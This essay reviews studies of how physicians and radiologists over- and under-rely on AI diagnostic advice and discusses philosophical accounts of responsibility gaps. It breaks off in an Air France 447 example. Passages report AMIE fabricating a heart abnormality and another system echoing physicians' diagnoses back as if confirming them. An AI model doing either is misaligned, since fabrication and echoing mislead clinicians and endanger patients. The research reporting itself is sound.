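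Physicians who have learned about AI's weaknesses still follow its wrong advice. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, which they published in *NEJM AI* as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

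The physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. Using the advice was optional, but according to NEJM Clinician about 70% of each group used it. The trial shows that 20 hours of training is not enough to prevent the problem. It does not show that training is ineffective, as is sometimes concluded, because it had no comparison group of untrained physicians, who might have done much worse.

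An expert who gives the same wrong answer as an AI system may have reached it independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and an AI system produced diagnoses in the background whether or not the doctor could see them. When the system was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it.

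On these figures, more than two-thirds of the agreement with wrong advice would have occurred without the advice. The remaining 17 percentage points could be automation bias or chance, since the difference was not statistically significant. A study that only counts how often experts agree with a system's mistakes will overstate how often the system misled them, especially in difficult cases where people and AI tend to make the same mistakes.

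### What planted errors can and cannot show

Researchers plant errors because real ones are too rare, and too hard to identify, to study easily. They also know the right answer when they plant an error, and random assignment lets them show that the wrong advice caused worse decisions. Records from real clinics rarely support such causal conclusions. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* discusses 102,059 virtual primary-care visits in which clinicians chose the AI system's top diagnosis 60.9% of the time. They had seen the system's list before choosing, so they may have agreed because the advice was good or because they deferred to it.

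Experiments with planted errors can't show how much harm to expect in practice. The treatment group in Pakistan received wrong recommendations in three of six cases. If the whole 14-point loss came from those three cases, each wrong recommendation lowered the score for its case by about 28 points. A system that was wrong in one case in ten would then lower the average score by about 3 points, and its correct advice in the other nine might more than make up for that.

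People probably trust a system more when it is wrong a tenth of the time than when it is wrong half the time, but this calculation assumes they trust it equally. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with AI help. Those with the better AI system read the résumés less carefully and performed worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one. Experts may therefore become worse at catching a system's errors as those errors become rarer. A high rate of planted errors exaggerates how often experts meet wrong advice, but it may understate how likely they are to follow it.

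Simulated cases also differ from practice because mistakes harm nobody, which may make participants less careful, and because a written case leaves out the patient, the colleagues and the later test results that might reveal an error. The experiments are still good evidence that experts at every level can be misled, and they are useful for comparing ways of presenting advice, but they are a poor guide to how many patients a particular system will harm.

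### Learning from results

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether 105 physicians could discover that an AI system was bad by watching what happened to their patients. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the labels were uninformative.

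The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled "high sensitivity" and 56% of those labelled "low sensitivity". Because the drug worked equally well for everyone, this difference would mean about 17 fewer recoveries for every 100 "low sensitivity" patients. After all 60 patients, the physicians still rated the drug as more effective in the "high sensitivity" group (69.5 on a scale of 0 to 100) than in the "low sensitivity" group (51), although the correct rating was 50 for both.

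In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for one group and 47.2 for the other, although the correct rating was zero. So they accepted the false labels and also believed that the drug worked.

The labels influenced what evidence the physicians gathered as well as how they interpreted it. In the first experiment, each physician left an average of only about three of her 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients do without the drug. But she could still have compared the recovery rates of treated patients in the two groups, and those rates were the same.

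Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that some deference was reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no patient histories and might have assumed that someone had already validated the system. A real specialist would have more information, but she would find it harder to learn from results because real outcomes arrive late, patients differ and she would not see 60 similar cases in a row, and learning from results is even harder for judges deciding on bail.

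### Where advice improves decisions

The strongest evidence that AI advice helps experts comes from breast cancer screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

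Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and had 44% less reading work. Extra detections are less valuable if other cancers are missed, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*). The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's test for showing that AI support was not materially worse. Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

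Unlike the experiments with planted errors, the trial produced results from real patients at real error rates. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. It also compared two ways of organizing a screening programme. The software changed both how many radiologists read each mammogram and what they saw, so the results do not show how often radiologists accepted or rejected the software's marks.

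The results of MASAI and the eye-tracking study are compatible. Suppose a system fails to mark 10 of every 100 cancers, and that the missing marks lead radiologists to find only four of those ten instead of seven. The programme still finds more cancers overall if the system's marks help radiologists find at least four more among the other 90. But the women with the three newly missed cancers are worse off than they would have been without the system.

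Results in colonoscopy are similar. In a trial of 685 patients, software that marks possible growths on the screen raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. However, another study suggests that once doctors are used to the software, they may find fewer growths without it than they did before. Sánchez points out that in both tasks the software directs attention to a particular spot, which a doctor can easily check by looking.

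Experts can also benefit from advice that takes more work to check. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) gave nine general cardiologists the records of 107 real patients who might have an inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one with help from AMIE, an experimental language-model system from Google, and one without. Those with AMIE could read its assessment, ask AMIE questions in a chat window and look at the original scans and test results.

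Heart specialists then compared the assessments without knowing which were AI-assisted. They preferred the assisted assessment for 46.7% of patients and the unassisted one for 32.7%. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones, and important omissions in 17.8% and 37.4%, respectively.

The cardiologists caught some of AMIE's mistakes. In one case it invented an abnormality of the heart muscle, then withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. In another it concluded that one of two conflicting measurements of heart function must be wrong. The cardiologist checked the chart and found that both were right, because the patient had been treated between the tests. This is a real example of the "broken leg", because AMIE did not have the dates.

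The cardiologists reported a probably significant fabrication in 6.5% of cases, but that figure includes only the fabrications they noticed. They were also working from past records, with no patient waiting. The study shows that experts can make good use of the system's advice when they have the raw data and a way to question the system, but it doesn't show how often they would do so on a busy ward.

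### Rejecting advice that is right

Concern about automation bias can lead people to overlook the opposite problem, that experts may give AI advice too little weight. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose difficult written cases with or without GPT-4, in addition to their usual resources. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

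These physicians had access to far more accurate advice than they could produce themselves, yet they gained almost nothing from it. The trial did not establish why, but Goh and colleagues suggested that some physicians wrote poor prompts, and that others held on to their first impression and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. Only the second explanation describes under-reliance, because a physician must receive correct advice in order to reject it.

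A study of radiologists found a similar result that prompting cannot explain. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a medical conference report, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described a randomized study in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI system was more accurate than 78% of them on one standard measure, but seeing its output did not improve their performance on average. They gave the output too little weight, which Rajpurkar calls *automation neglect*. The output helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the system was confident, and it did harm when the system was unsure.

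*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial in ordinary practice at 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to use medical records with or without a built-in language model. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors. The model checked their notes automatically and alerted them when it detected a problem. Among 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the other group. After adjustment, the estimate favoured the AI group, but not by enough to rule out chance.

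An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious kind of alert, and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. It had rated the advice as safe in all but 82 cases, so most of the unjustified decisions were almost certainly failures to act fully on good advice.

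Better use of the alerts might not have changed the main result much, because treatment failure was already rare. The trial also did not establish why the officers responded to the alerts as they did. They may have had too little time, too many alerts or no access to the recommended test. Fear of lawsuits could also lead an expert to accept or reject advice, depending on which choice she expects a court to punish.

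### Expert plus AI against AI alone

Most studies compare how well experts do with and without AI. A hospital deciding whether to keep an expert involved for the sake of accuracy also needs to know whether the expert and the AI together do better than the AI alone.

In experiments so far, people working with AI have on average done worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the system. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments covering many tasks and kinds of participant. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. People with AI scored 0.23 below the better of the two alone, though 0.64 above people alone. The combination beat people by 0.46 when they were better than the system at the task, but trailed the system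 by 0.54 when it was better.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an October 2026 update by the same group, found much the same result with far more data. Across 1,955 comparisons, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The margins of error overlap with those from 2024, so the larger shortfall does not show that people have become worse at using AI.

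It is tempting to blame automation bias for this shortfall, but over-reliance alone cannot produce it. An expert who accepted every piece of advice would score exactly what the system scores. On questions with a right answer:

accuracy together = accuracy of AI alone + wrong advice corrected − right advice rejected

where the last two terms are shares of all cases. If a combination does worse than the system alone, the people in it must have rejected right advice more often than they corrected wrong advice. Automation bias matters because it reduces the number of corrections, but the losses come from under-reliance. Telling experts to be more sceptical could therefore make things worse where the system is already the more accurate of the two, unless their scepticism falls mainly on the wrong advice.

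Newer medical studies mostly fit the pattern. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested 70 physicians on cases like those in Goh's trial, using a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnosis with the physician's and commented on the differences. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with the system, depending on whether the physician or the system gave a diagnosis first. The system alone scored around 90%, but its lead over the assisted physicians was not statistically significant. This is a much better result than in Goh's trial, and it suggests that the form of collaboration matters. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of clinicians who worked with language models and found that the combination did not consistently beat the model alone.

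These comparisons favour the system in two ways. Vaccaro's benchmark is whichever of the human alone or the AI alone turned out to be better, but an institution has to choose beforehand and may choose wrongly. And in a written case, someone has already examined the patient, ordered the tests and decided what to include, so "AI alone" means that the AI does only the last step. The results are a serious reason to let a more accurate system decide that step, at least where only accuracy matters, but they are much weaker evidence for replacing the physician who gathered the information.

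### What helps experts use advice well

The most common proposal is to explain the AI's recommendations, on the theory that experts who see the reasons can tell when a recommendation is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. Sánchez adds that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, so a persuasive one may have little to do with how the system reached its answer.

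In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with no AI advice or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without advice. The gains from the single diagnosis and the list were smaller and could be due to chance.

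The list of five diagnoses seems to have been the most misleading format. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% when the AI gave a single wrong diagnosis and 30% when it gave a wrong diagnosis with reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of other possibilities.

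The case for step-by-step reasoning is weaker than the 12-point gain suggests. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. They also received better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning, 75% when it gave a single diagnosis and 65% for the first diagnosis when it gave a list. The gain remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy, but disappeared in cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

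Another remedy is to have experts decide before they see the advice, as Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement requires. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance, but it can also encourage people to defend their first answer and so increase under-reliance. In Everett's trial, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did about as well overall as those who answered first, and scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Those who answered first still benefited from the advice. After they saw it, their scores on those same two parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

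In the trial, the system also often failed to follow its instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that the system's output then included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases examined, compared with 3% when the system answered first. A physician could easily mistake this repetition for confirmation. A simple remedy is to have the system produce its answer before it receives the physician's.

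Warnings about a system's general reliability seem to do little by themselves, and they don't help an expert decide which pieces of advice to doubt. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, describes clinicians who followed incorrect advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a more specific warning. In the study, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation, averaged from three AI models of different families.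 Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

The physicians received both cues together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. If most of the benefit came from the traffic light, the physicians were helped more by a second opinion from three other AI systems than by a nudge. Planted errors are a favourable test for such a system, because the researchers put them into one model's advice and the other models were unlikely to make the same ones. When a real model misreads a case, others may misread it in the same way and rate the wrong advice highly. A hospital that wants to use traffic lights should therefore first test them on mistakes its own system has made.

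## Whether deference leaves no one morally responsible

A radiologist who defers to an AI system because of its track record may have excellent grounds for her report and still miss a bleed. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is then morally responsible for the harm. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would cause harms for which nobody could fairly be blamed. His argument needs some changes to apply when an expert must approve each decision.

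### The argument from control and knowledge

For an ordinary machine, Matthias thinks the operating manual settles who is responsible. It describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it can predict and control the machine, and she accepts responsibility by switching it on. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Nobody can write such a manual for a learning system. Its behaviour comes from examples, and even its developer can find out what a neural network has learned only by testing it. The argument has four premises:

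1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and enough knowledge of what she was doing.
2. The user of a learning system lacks the control or knowledge to be responsible for its mistakes.
3. So does the developer, and so does everyone else involved.
4. Someone ought to be responsible for the harm.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that no one is responsible, and premise 4 makes this a gap. As Kiener points out in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets either, but we don't call that a gap because we don't expect anyone to be.

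Matthias's medical example is a system that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images. Its programmer set it to miss as few cancers as possible, which meant more false alarms, and these can cause patients distress and expense. Matthias thinks the programmer made the best choice available and so is not responsible for the false alarms. In a note he considers having a human expert check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He rejects the idea because the system is meant for places without an expert, and if an expert were available for every machine, nobody would need the machine. That last claim has turned out to be wrong, since radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial used an AI system and still read every mammogram.

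### When an expert approves each decision

If a radiologist must approve each output, the system cannot harm a patient without her approval. If she also has the time and authority to reject its advice, she has the control that Matthias's operators lack, and the dispute is mainly about whether she knows enough to be morally responsible. If she lacks either, blaming her makes her a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system she barely controls.

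*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a radiologist who thinks a tumour may be malignant. An AI system with a better record than his classifies the tumour as benign with high confidence. He defers to the system and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. The radiologist chose freely but could not tell that this particular classification was wrong.

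*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) argues that a person in the radiologist's position is responsible for the decision only if he has an explanation of the system's recommendation. Its example is Herbert, a personnel manager whose software ranks a Black woman called April last, perhaps because of her race and sex. If Herbert follows the ranking without knowing why the software ranked her last, he may be responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her. Similarly, the radiologist would be responsible for not recommending a biopsy, but perhaps not for leaving a cancer untreated.

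If the knowledge condition requires an expert to know that the advice is wrong, then anyone who defers in good faith escapes responsibility for the result. If it only requires her to know the risk, knowing the error rate may be enough. Matthias does not accept statistics as an answer, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a particular lift will. But people often have to answer for risks that they know only as percentages. A surgeon who recommends an operation that kills 2% of patients must be able to defend taking that risk, although he cannot know which patients will die. Similarly, an expert who defers to an AI system is responsible for taking the risk, and whether she deserves blame depends on whether it was worth taking.

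By this standard, the radiologist with the tumour patient may be less innocent than Lang and colleagues suppose. They defend him because he knew the system was more accurate and could not find out why it disagreed with him. That is a good reason to believe the tumour is probably benign, but a biopsy can still be worth doing. On the invented figures used earlier for bleeds, if a radiologist sees a bleed and a system with 99% sensitivity and specificity finds none, there is still a 2% chance of one. Where a 2% chance justifies a precaution, an expert who omits it makes a mistake that the system's opacity does not excuse.

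### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Some philosophers trace responsibility for an AI error back to an earlier choice, just as a drunk driver who cannot control his car is to blame for a crash because he chose to drink. On this view, the expert could not have known that the particular output was wrong, but she had control and knowledge when she chose to rely on the system. Those who blame her for that choice deny premise 2, and those who trace the harm to the developer or the hospital deny premise 3.

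Lang and colleagues discuss the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's view that whoever delegates a task is responsible for the result. On this view, hospital staff who use software to run a lottery for scarce treatments are as responsible for the outcome as if they had thrown darts at a board. Lang and colleagues reply that the staff had already decided to allocate the treatments by lottery and used the software only to draw lots. The radiologist, by contrast, was using the system to help him decide what to do.

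Gong (2025) proposes placing responsibility mainly on people who voluntarily did something that left the situation out of control and who expected to benefit from it. Gong thinks that, in theory, every apparent responsibility gap involves at least one such person. In a hospital, this rule would often make the managers who bought the system to save reading time, or the company that sold it, responsible before the radiologist. Expecting a benefit is a good reason to make someone bear the cost of an accident, but it doesn't show that they did anything wrong.

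The main difficulty with tracing as an account of blame is that the earlier decision may not have been wrong. The drunk driver did wrong when he drank before driving, but a radiologist who decides to rely on a well-tested system has done nothing wrong. If the system is much more accurate than she is, she may even have a duty to rely on it, and blaming her for the result would then punish her for doing what she ought to have done. Blaming the developers doesn't always help either. Baum and colleagues note that if nobody could have foreseen a system's fault, there may be no one to hold indirectly responsible for it.

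Tracing responsibility to an earlier choice works when that choice was careless. Babushkina argues in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe* that people who rely on AI remain free and able to look for relevant information, so they may be to blame for their own ignorance. A radiologist who never read her hospital's figures on where the software fails cannot excuse herself by saying she didn't know. If the hospital never collected any figures, its managers are more likely to be at fault. Investigating such choices will close many apparent responsibility gaps, but a gap can remain where all the choices were reasonable.

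### An abundance of responsibility

Kiener denies premise 1, at least for one kind of responsibility. He starts from an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to say that the death was bad luck and nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the parents may demand an answer, and that the driver should explain what happened, assure them that he took care and acknowledge his part in the death.

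Kiener calls this *strict moral answerability*, "strict" because it does not depend on fault. A person has it if she caused or contributed to a harm and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if she could not have predicted or prevented it. To explain why the driver owes an answer, Kiener borrows the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. For example, a parent who cannot take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver's precautions failed to protect the child, so the next best thing he can do is answer to the parents.

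When an AI system causes harm, many people may meet both conditions. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip less well in the wet. The car skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Kiener holds that both people are answerable for the whole crash, because one person's duty to answer doesn't disappear when others share it. After a missed bleed, the radiologist, the manager who set her reading time and the engineers who chose the software's threshold could all owe the family an answer. For Kiener, the problem is instead that there are too many people to hold them all answerable, and that it would be unjust to pick out only some.

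Critics can object that the family wants someone to blame, and that answers without blame leave the original gap open. Kiener replies that blame may still be appropriate if an inquiry finds fault. If it finds none, he thinks critics must explain why anyone needs to be blamed. This reply is convincing when everyone really did act well.

A more troubling objection is that the answers may explain very little. Kiener allows the lorry driver to say, in effect, that he did his best and failed for reasons beyond his control. If twenty people each said that to the patient's family, the family would still not know why the software missed the bleed.

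### When nobody can explain

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) treat this missing explanation as a separate responsibility gap. The other three are gaps in culpability, in the duty of public bodies to explain themselves, and in people's awareness of their obligations to prevent harm. They give the example of a doctor who cannot explain an AI-assisted diagnosis to a patient, as in Bjerring and Busch's case of Mary. The doctor's inability to explain is a gap even if the diagnosis is correct and nobody has done anything wrong.

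Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that gaps in culpability are real too, but their distinction supports the view that gaps in answerability matter more. On this view, premise 4 is usually true if it means that someone ought to give an explanation, and often false if it means that someone ought to take the blame. The view is compatible with Kiener's, because he mainly asks who has a duty to answer, while Santoni de Sio and Mecacci ask who is able to.

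The problem is probably worse in government than in medicine. Officials who once dealt with people face to face and had discretion over their cases have lost much of that discretion to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors who could not or would not explain errors in the systems that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits.

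One objection to this view is that experts have always made decisions they could not fully explain. Lang and colleagues cite the philosopher Alex London, who points out that doctors often rely on an overall impression of a patient that they document poorly. A radiologist can also justify deferring to the software without explaining its output. She might say that it misses 1% of such bleeds at her hospital, that she misses 10%, and that she had no special reason to doubt it in this case. A judge who detains someone because of a risk score has no comparable error rate to cite, so he is much less able to justify his decision.

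### Taking on responsibility

Lang and colleagues accept that opaque medical AI creates responsibility gaps, but they argue that people who are not to blame for a harm can close these gaps by agreeing to take on some responsibility for it. The idea that someone can do this simply by saying so comes from Kiener's earlier paper, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* (2022).

Lang and colleagues divide the work by usual roles. Clinicians and their hospital would explain the system's recommendations to patients, and would apologise and help put things right after a harm. Developers would try to anticipate where errors will occur and prevent them from recurring. The radiologist might tell the patient that she relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes, that this caused grave harm, and that she is sorry to have failed in her duty. The hospital might help with the costs, and the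 developer would use the error to improve the system.

They argue that the people involved should take on responsibility because they knowingly chose a system whose mistakes nobody could fully predict or explain. They describe the choice using Shlomo Cohen's concept of "forced supererogation", in which accepting the responsibility is especially praiseworthy and refusing it is wrong, yet a person who refuses does not deserve blame. This is hard to apply to a company. If the developer declines to do its share, the family can say that it acted wrongly but cannot blame it, and the proposal includes no way to make it cooperate.

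There may also be less burdensome ways to help the patient. Da Silva (2024) argues in *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* that someone should fill a gap only if nothing else would achieve the same good. A no-fault compensation scheme could pay the patient without placing the burden on one person, and with less risk of making that person a scapegoat. Lang and colleagues answer the worry that an apology will invite a lawsuit by saying that better tools should reduce errors overall. That may reassure a hospital, but it doesn't help a radiologist whose apology leads to a lawsuit.

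A compensation scheme doesn't provide an apology, an explanation or a change in how a department works, so this objection defeats only part of the proposal. Lang and colleagues mention a New York hospital that mistakenly discharged a 12-year-old boy, who died of sepsis soon afterwards. The hospital then changed its discharge rules, which Lang and colleagues think it owed to the boy as well as to future patients. If an AI system is opaque, however, its developers may be unable to find the cause of an error, even if they have agreed to take responsibility for it. They can still retrain the system and check whether it makes fewer mistakes. Lang and colleagues leave open whether their proposal would suit other fields, but they think it might work in those with a clear organisational structure, such as the armed forces or the police.

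### Three missed bleeds

Three cases show where these positions differ. In each, a radiologist reports no bleed, the patient receives the clot-dissolving drug t-PA, and a bleed that was already there causes brain damage.

- *The undetectable error.* The radiologist cannot decide whether a faint spot is a bleed. The software, which her hospital has tested thoroughly and found more accurate than its radiologists on such scans, raises no flag. She defers to it. Nothing available to her would have revealed the mistake, and the remaining risk was low enough to justify giving the drug.
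- *The ignored evidence.* The software raises no flag, but she notices a bright spot that was absent from a scan six months ago. She knows that this suggests a bleed and that the software did not see the old scan. She reports no bleed anyway, because the software is usually right.
- *The recorded override.* The software flags a spot. She finds what looks like the same spot on the old scan, records that it is an unchanged calcification and reports no bleed. In fact, a small new bleed lies against the calcification.

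| Position | The undetectable error | The ignored evidence | The recorded override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias's argument | No one is culpable or answerable, which leaves a gap | The radiologist is both | No one is either, as in an ordinary accident |
| Tracing | No one is culpable unless an earlier choice was careless; those who chose to rely on the system are answerable | The radiologist is both | No one is culpable; the radiologist is answerable |
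| Kiener | No one is culpable; the radiologist, hospital staff and developers are answerable | The radiologist is culpable; all of them are answerable | No one is culpable; the radiologist and hospital staff are answerable |
| Gaps concern answerability | No one is culpable; the radiologist is answerable but cannot explain the error | The radiologist is both | No one is culpable; the radiologist is answerable and can explain |
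| Lang and colleagues | No one is culpable; clinicians, hospital and developer share the duties to answer and put things right | The radiologist is both; the others take on whatever remains | No one is culpable; the radiologist is answerable, and there is no gap to fill |

Matthias uses "responsible" for both culpability and answerability, so both have the same entry in his row. The other entries apply each position to cases its defenders do not discuss.

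Under all five positions, the radiologist who ignored the new spot is to blame, because she had both control and knowledge. The software's average accuracy does not excuse her, because she knew something important that the software had not taken into account. The hospital may share the blame if, for example, it penalised radiologists for disagreeing with the software.

The recorded override is blameless only because the reason was good: in the earlier invented figures, an unchanged spot reduced the chance of a bleed to 0.2%. If she had barely looked at the old scan, writing the reason down would not excuse her, though it would help others find out what she did. Kiener's list of answerable people is shorter in this case because the software gave correct advice, so its developers would not normally have contributed to the harm. They might have contributed if the software had raised so many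 false alarms that she had learned to dismiss its warnings.

The five positions disagree most about the undetectable error, and mainly about answerability. All five agree that no one is culpable if nobody was careless earlier. The radiologist acted as reasonably when she deferred to the software as when she overrode it, but she can tell the family less about why she deferred, because her decision rested partly on a system she cannot explain.

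### Bad luck or a gap?

A harm with no one to blame is not necessarily a gap. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who is steering a vehicle on Mars when it falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, so the technician could not have prevented the loss. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost, but he does not call this a gap. His lung cancer system seems no different, since he thinks that the programmer did as well as anyone could and that society accepts the risk because the benefits are greater. If so, premise 4 is false for that system's unavoidable errors. The patients harmed by those errors need help, but nobody has escaped blame they deserve.

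Several philosophers reach similar conclusions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe an argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI with bridges. A bridge sometimes collapses even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and we accept this if the risk is as low as technology allows and nobody bears an unfair share of it. In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), Hindriks and Veluwenkamp deny that responsibility gaps exist. They think that harms caused by machines are either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as designers and regulators, and that the important question is whether a machine's level of risk is acceptable.

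Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the comparison with bridges assumes what it needs to prove, which is that someone can set a standard of reasonable care for AI as engineers have for bridges. Their reply is stronger when nobody can measure a system's errors. A hospital can measure how many bleeds its software misses and decide whether the risk is acceptable. In many bail decisions the errors can't be measured, so it is much harder to show that a harm was bad luck.

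One way to tell bad luck from a responsibility gap is to imagine a single person with all the knowledge and control that the radiologist, the hospital and the developer had between them. If she would have made the same decision and done nothing wrong, the harm was bad luck. By this test the undetectable error was bad luck, because nobody knew of a reason to distrust the software on that scan.

Suppose instead that the developer knows it tested the software on very few patients with metal clips in the brain. The hospital knows it has started treating many such patients, and the radiologist knows neither fact. No rule or custom requires any of them to share what they know, and none has reason to suspect a problem. Anyone who knew both facts would have been reckless to rely on the software for these patients. The harm was avoidable, and someone ought to have had the job of preventing it, but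 nobody did. This is a responsibility gap that comes more from how the institutions divided knowledge and duties than from the software's ability to learn.

Such gaps in responsibility can arise without AI. Da Silva discusses a university committee in which every member votes against promoting a scholar, each because they think the scholar fails a different criterion. If the committee had voted on the criteria one at a time, the scholar would have passed them all. No single member is at fault, yet the scholar can reasonably feel that someone should answer for the result.

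An inquiry will often find that the developer should have disclosed the limits of its tests, or that the hospital should have asked about them. Either failure is ordinary carelessness, and tracing can establish who is to blame for it, so true gaps in culpability are probably uncommon. They also tend not to last. Once the first patient with a metal clip has been harmed and the reason is known, a developer who fails to warn other hospitals is to blame if the same thing happens to another patient.

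## Experts blamed for decisions they could not control

A responsibility gap leaves nobody to hold responsible for a harm. Often, though, the wrong person is blamed, or someone is blamed too much. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) called a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation instead of its operator, who takes the blame.

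### Air France Flight 447

In 2009 an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot shut off and the pilots had to take over. The plane also lost the automatic protection that normally prevents a stall, in which the wings meet the air too steeply to hold the aircraft up. One of the junior pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it.

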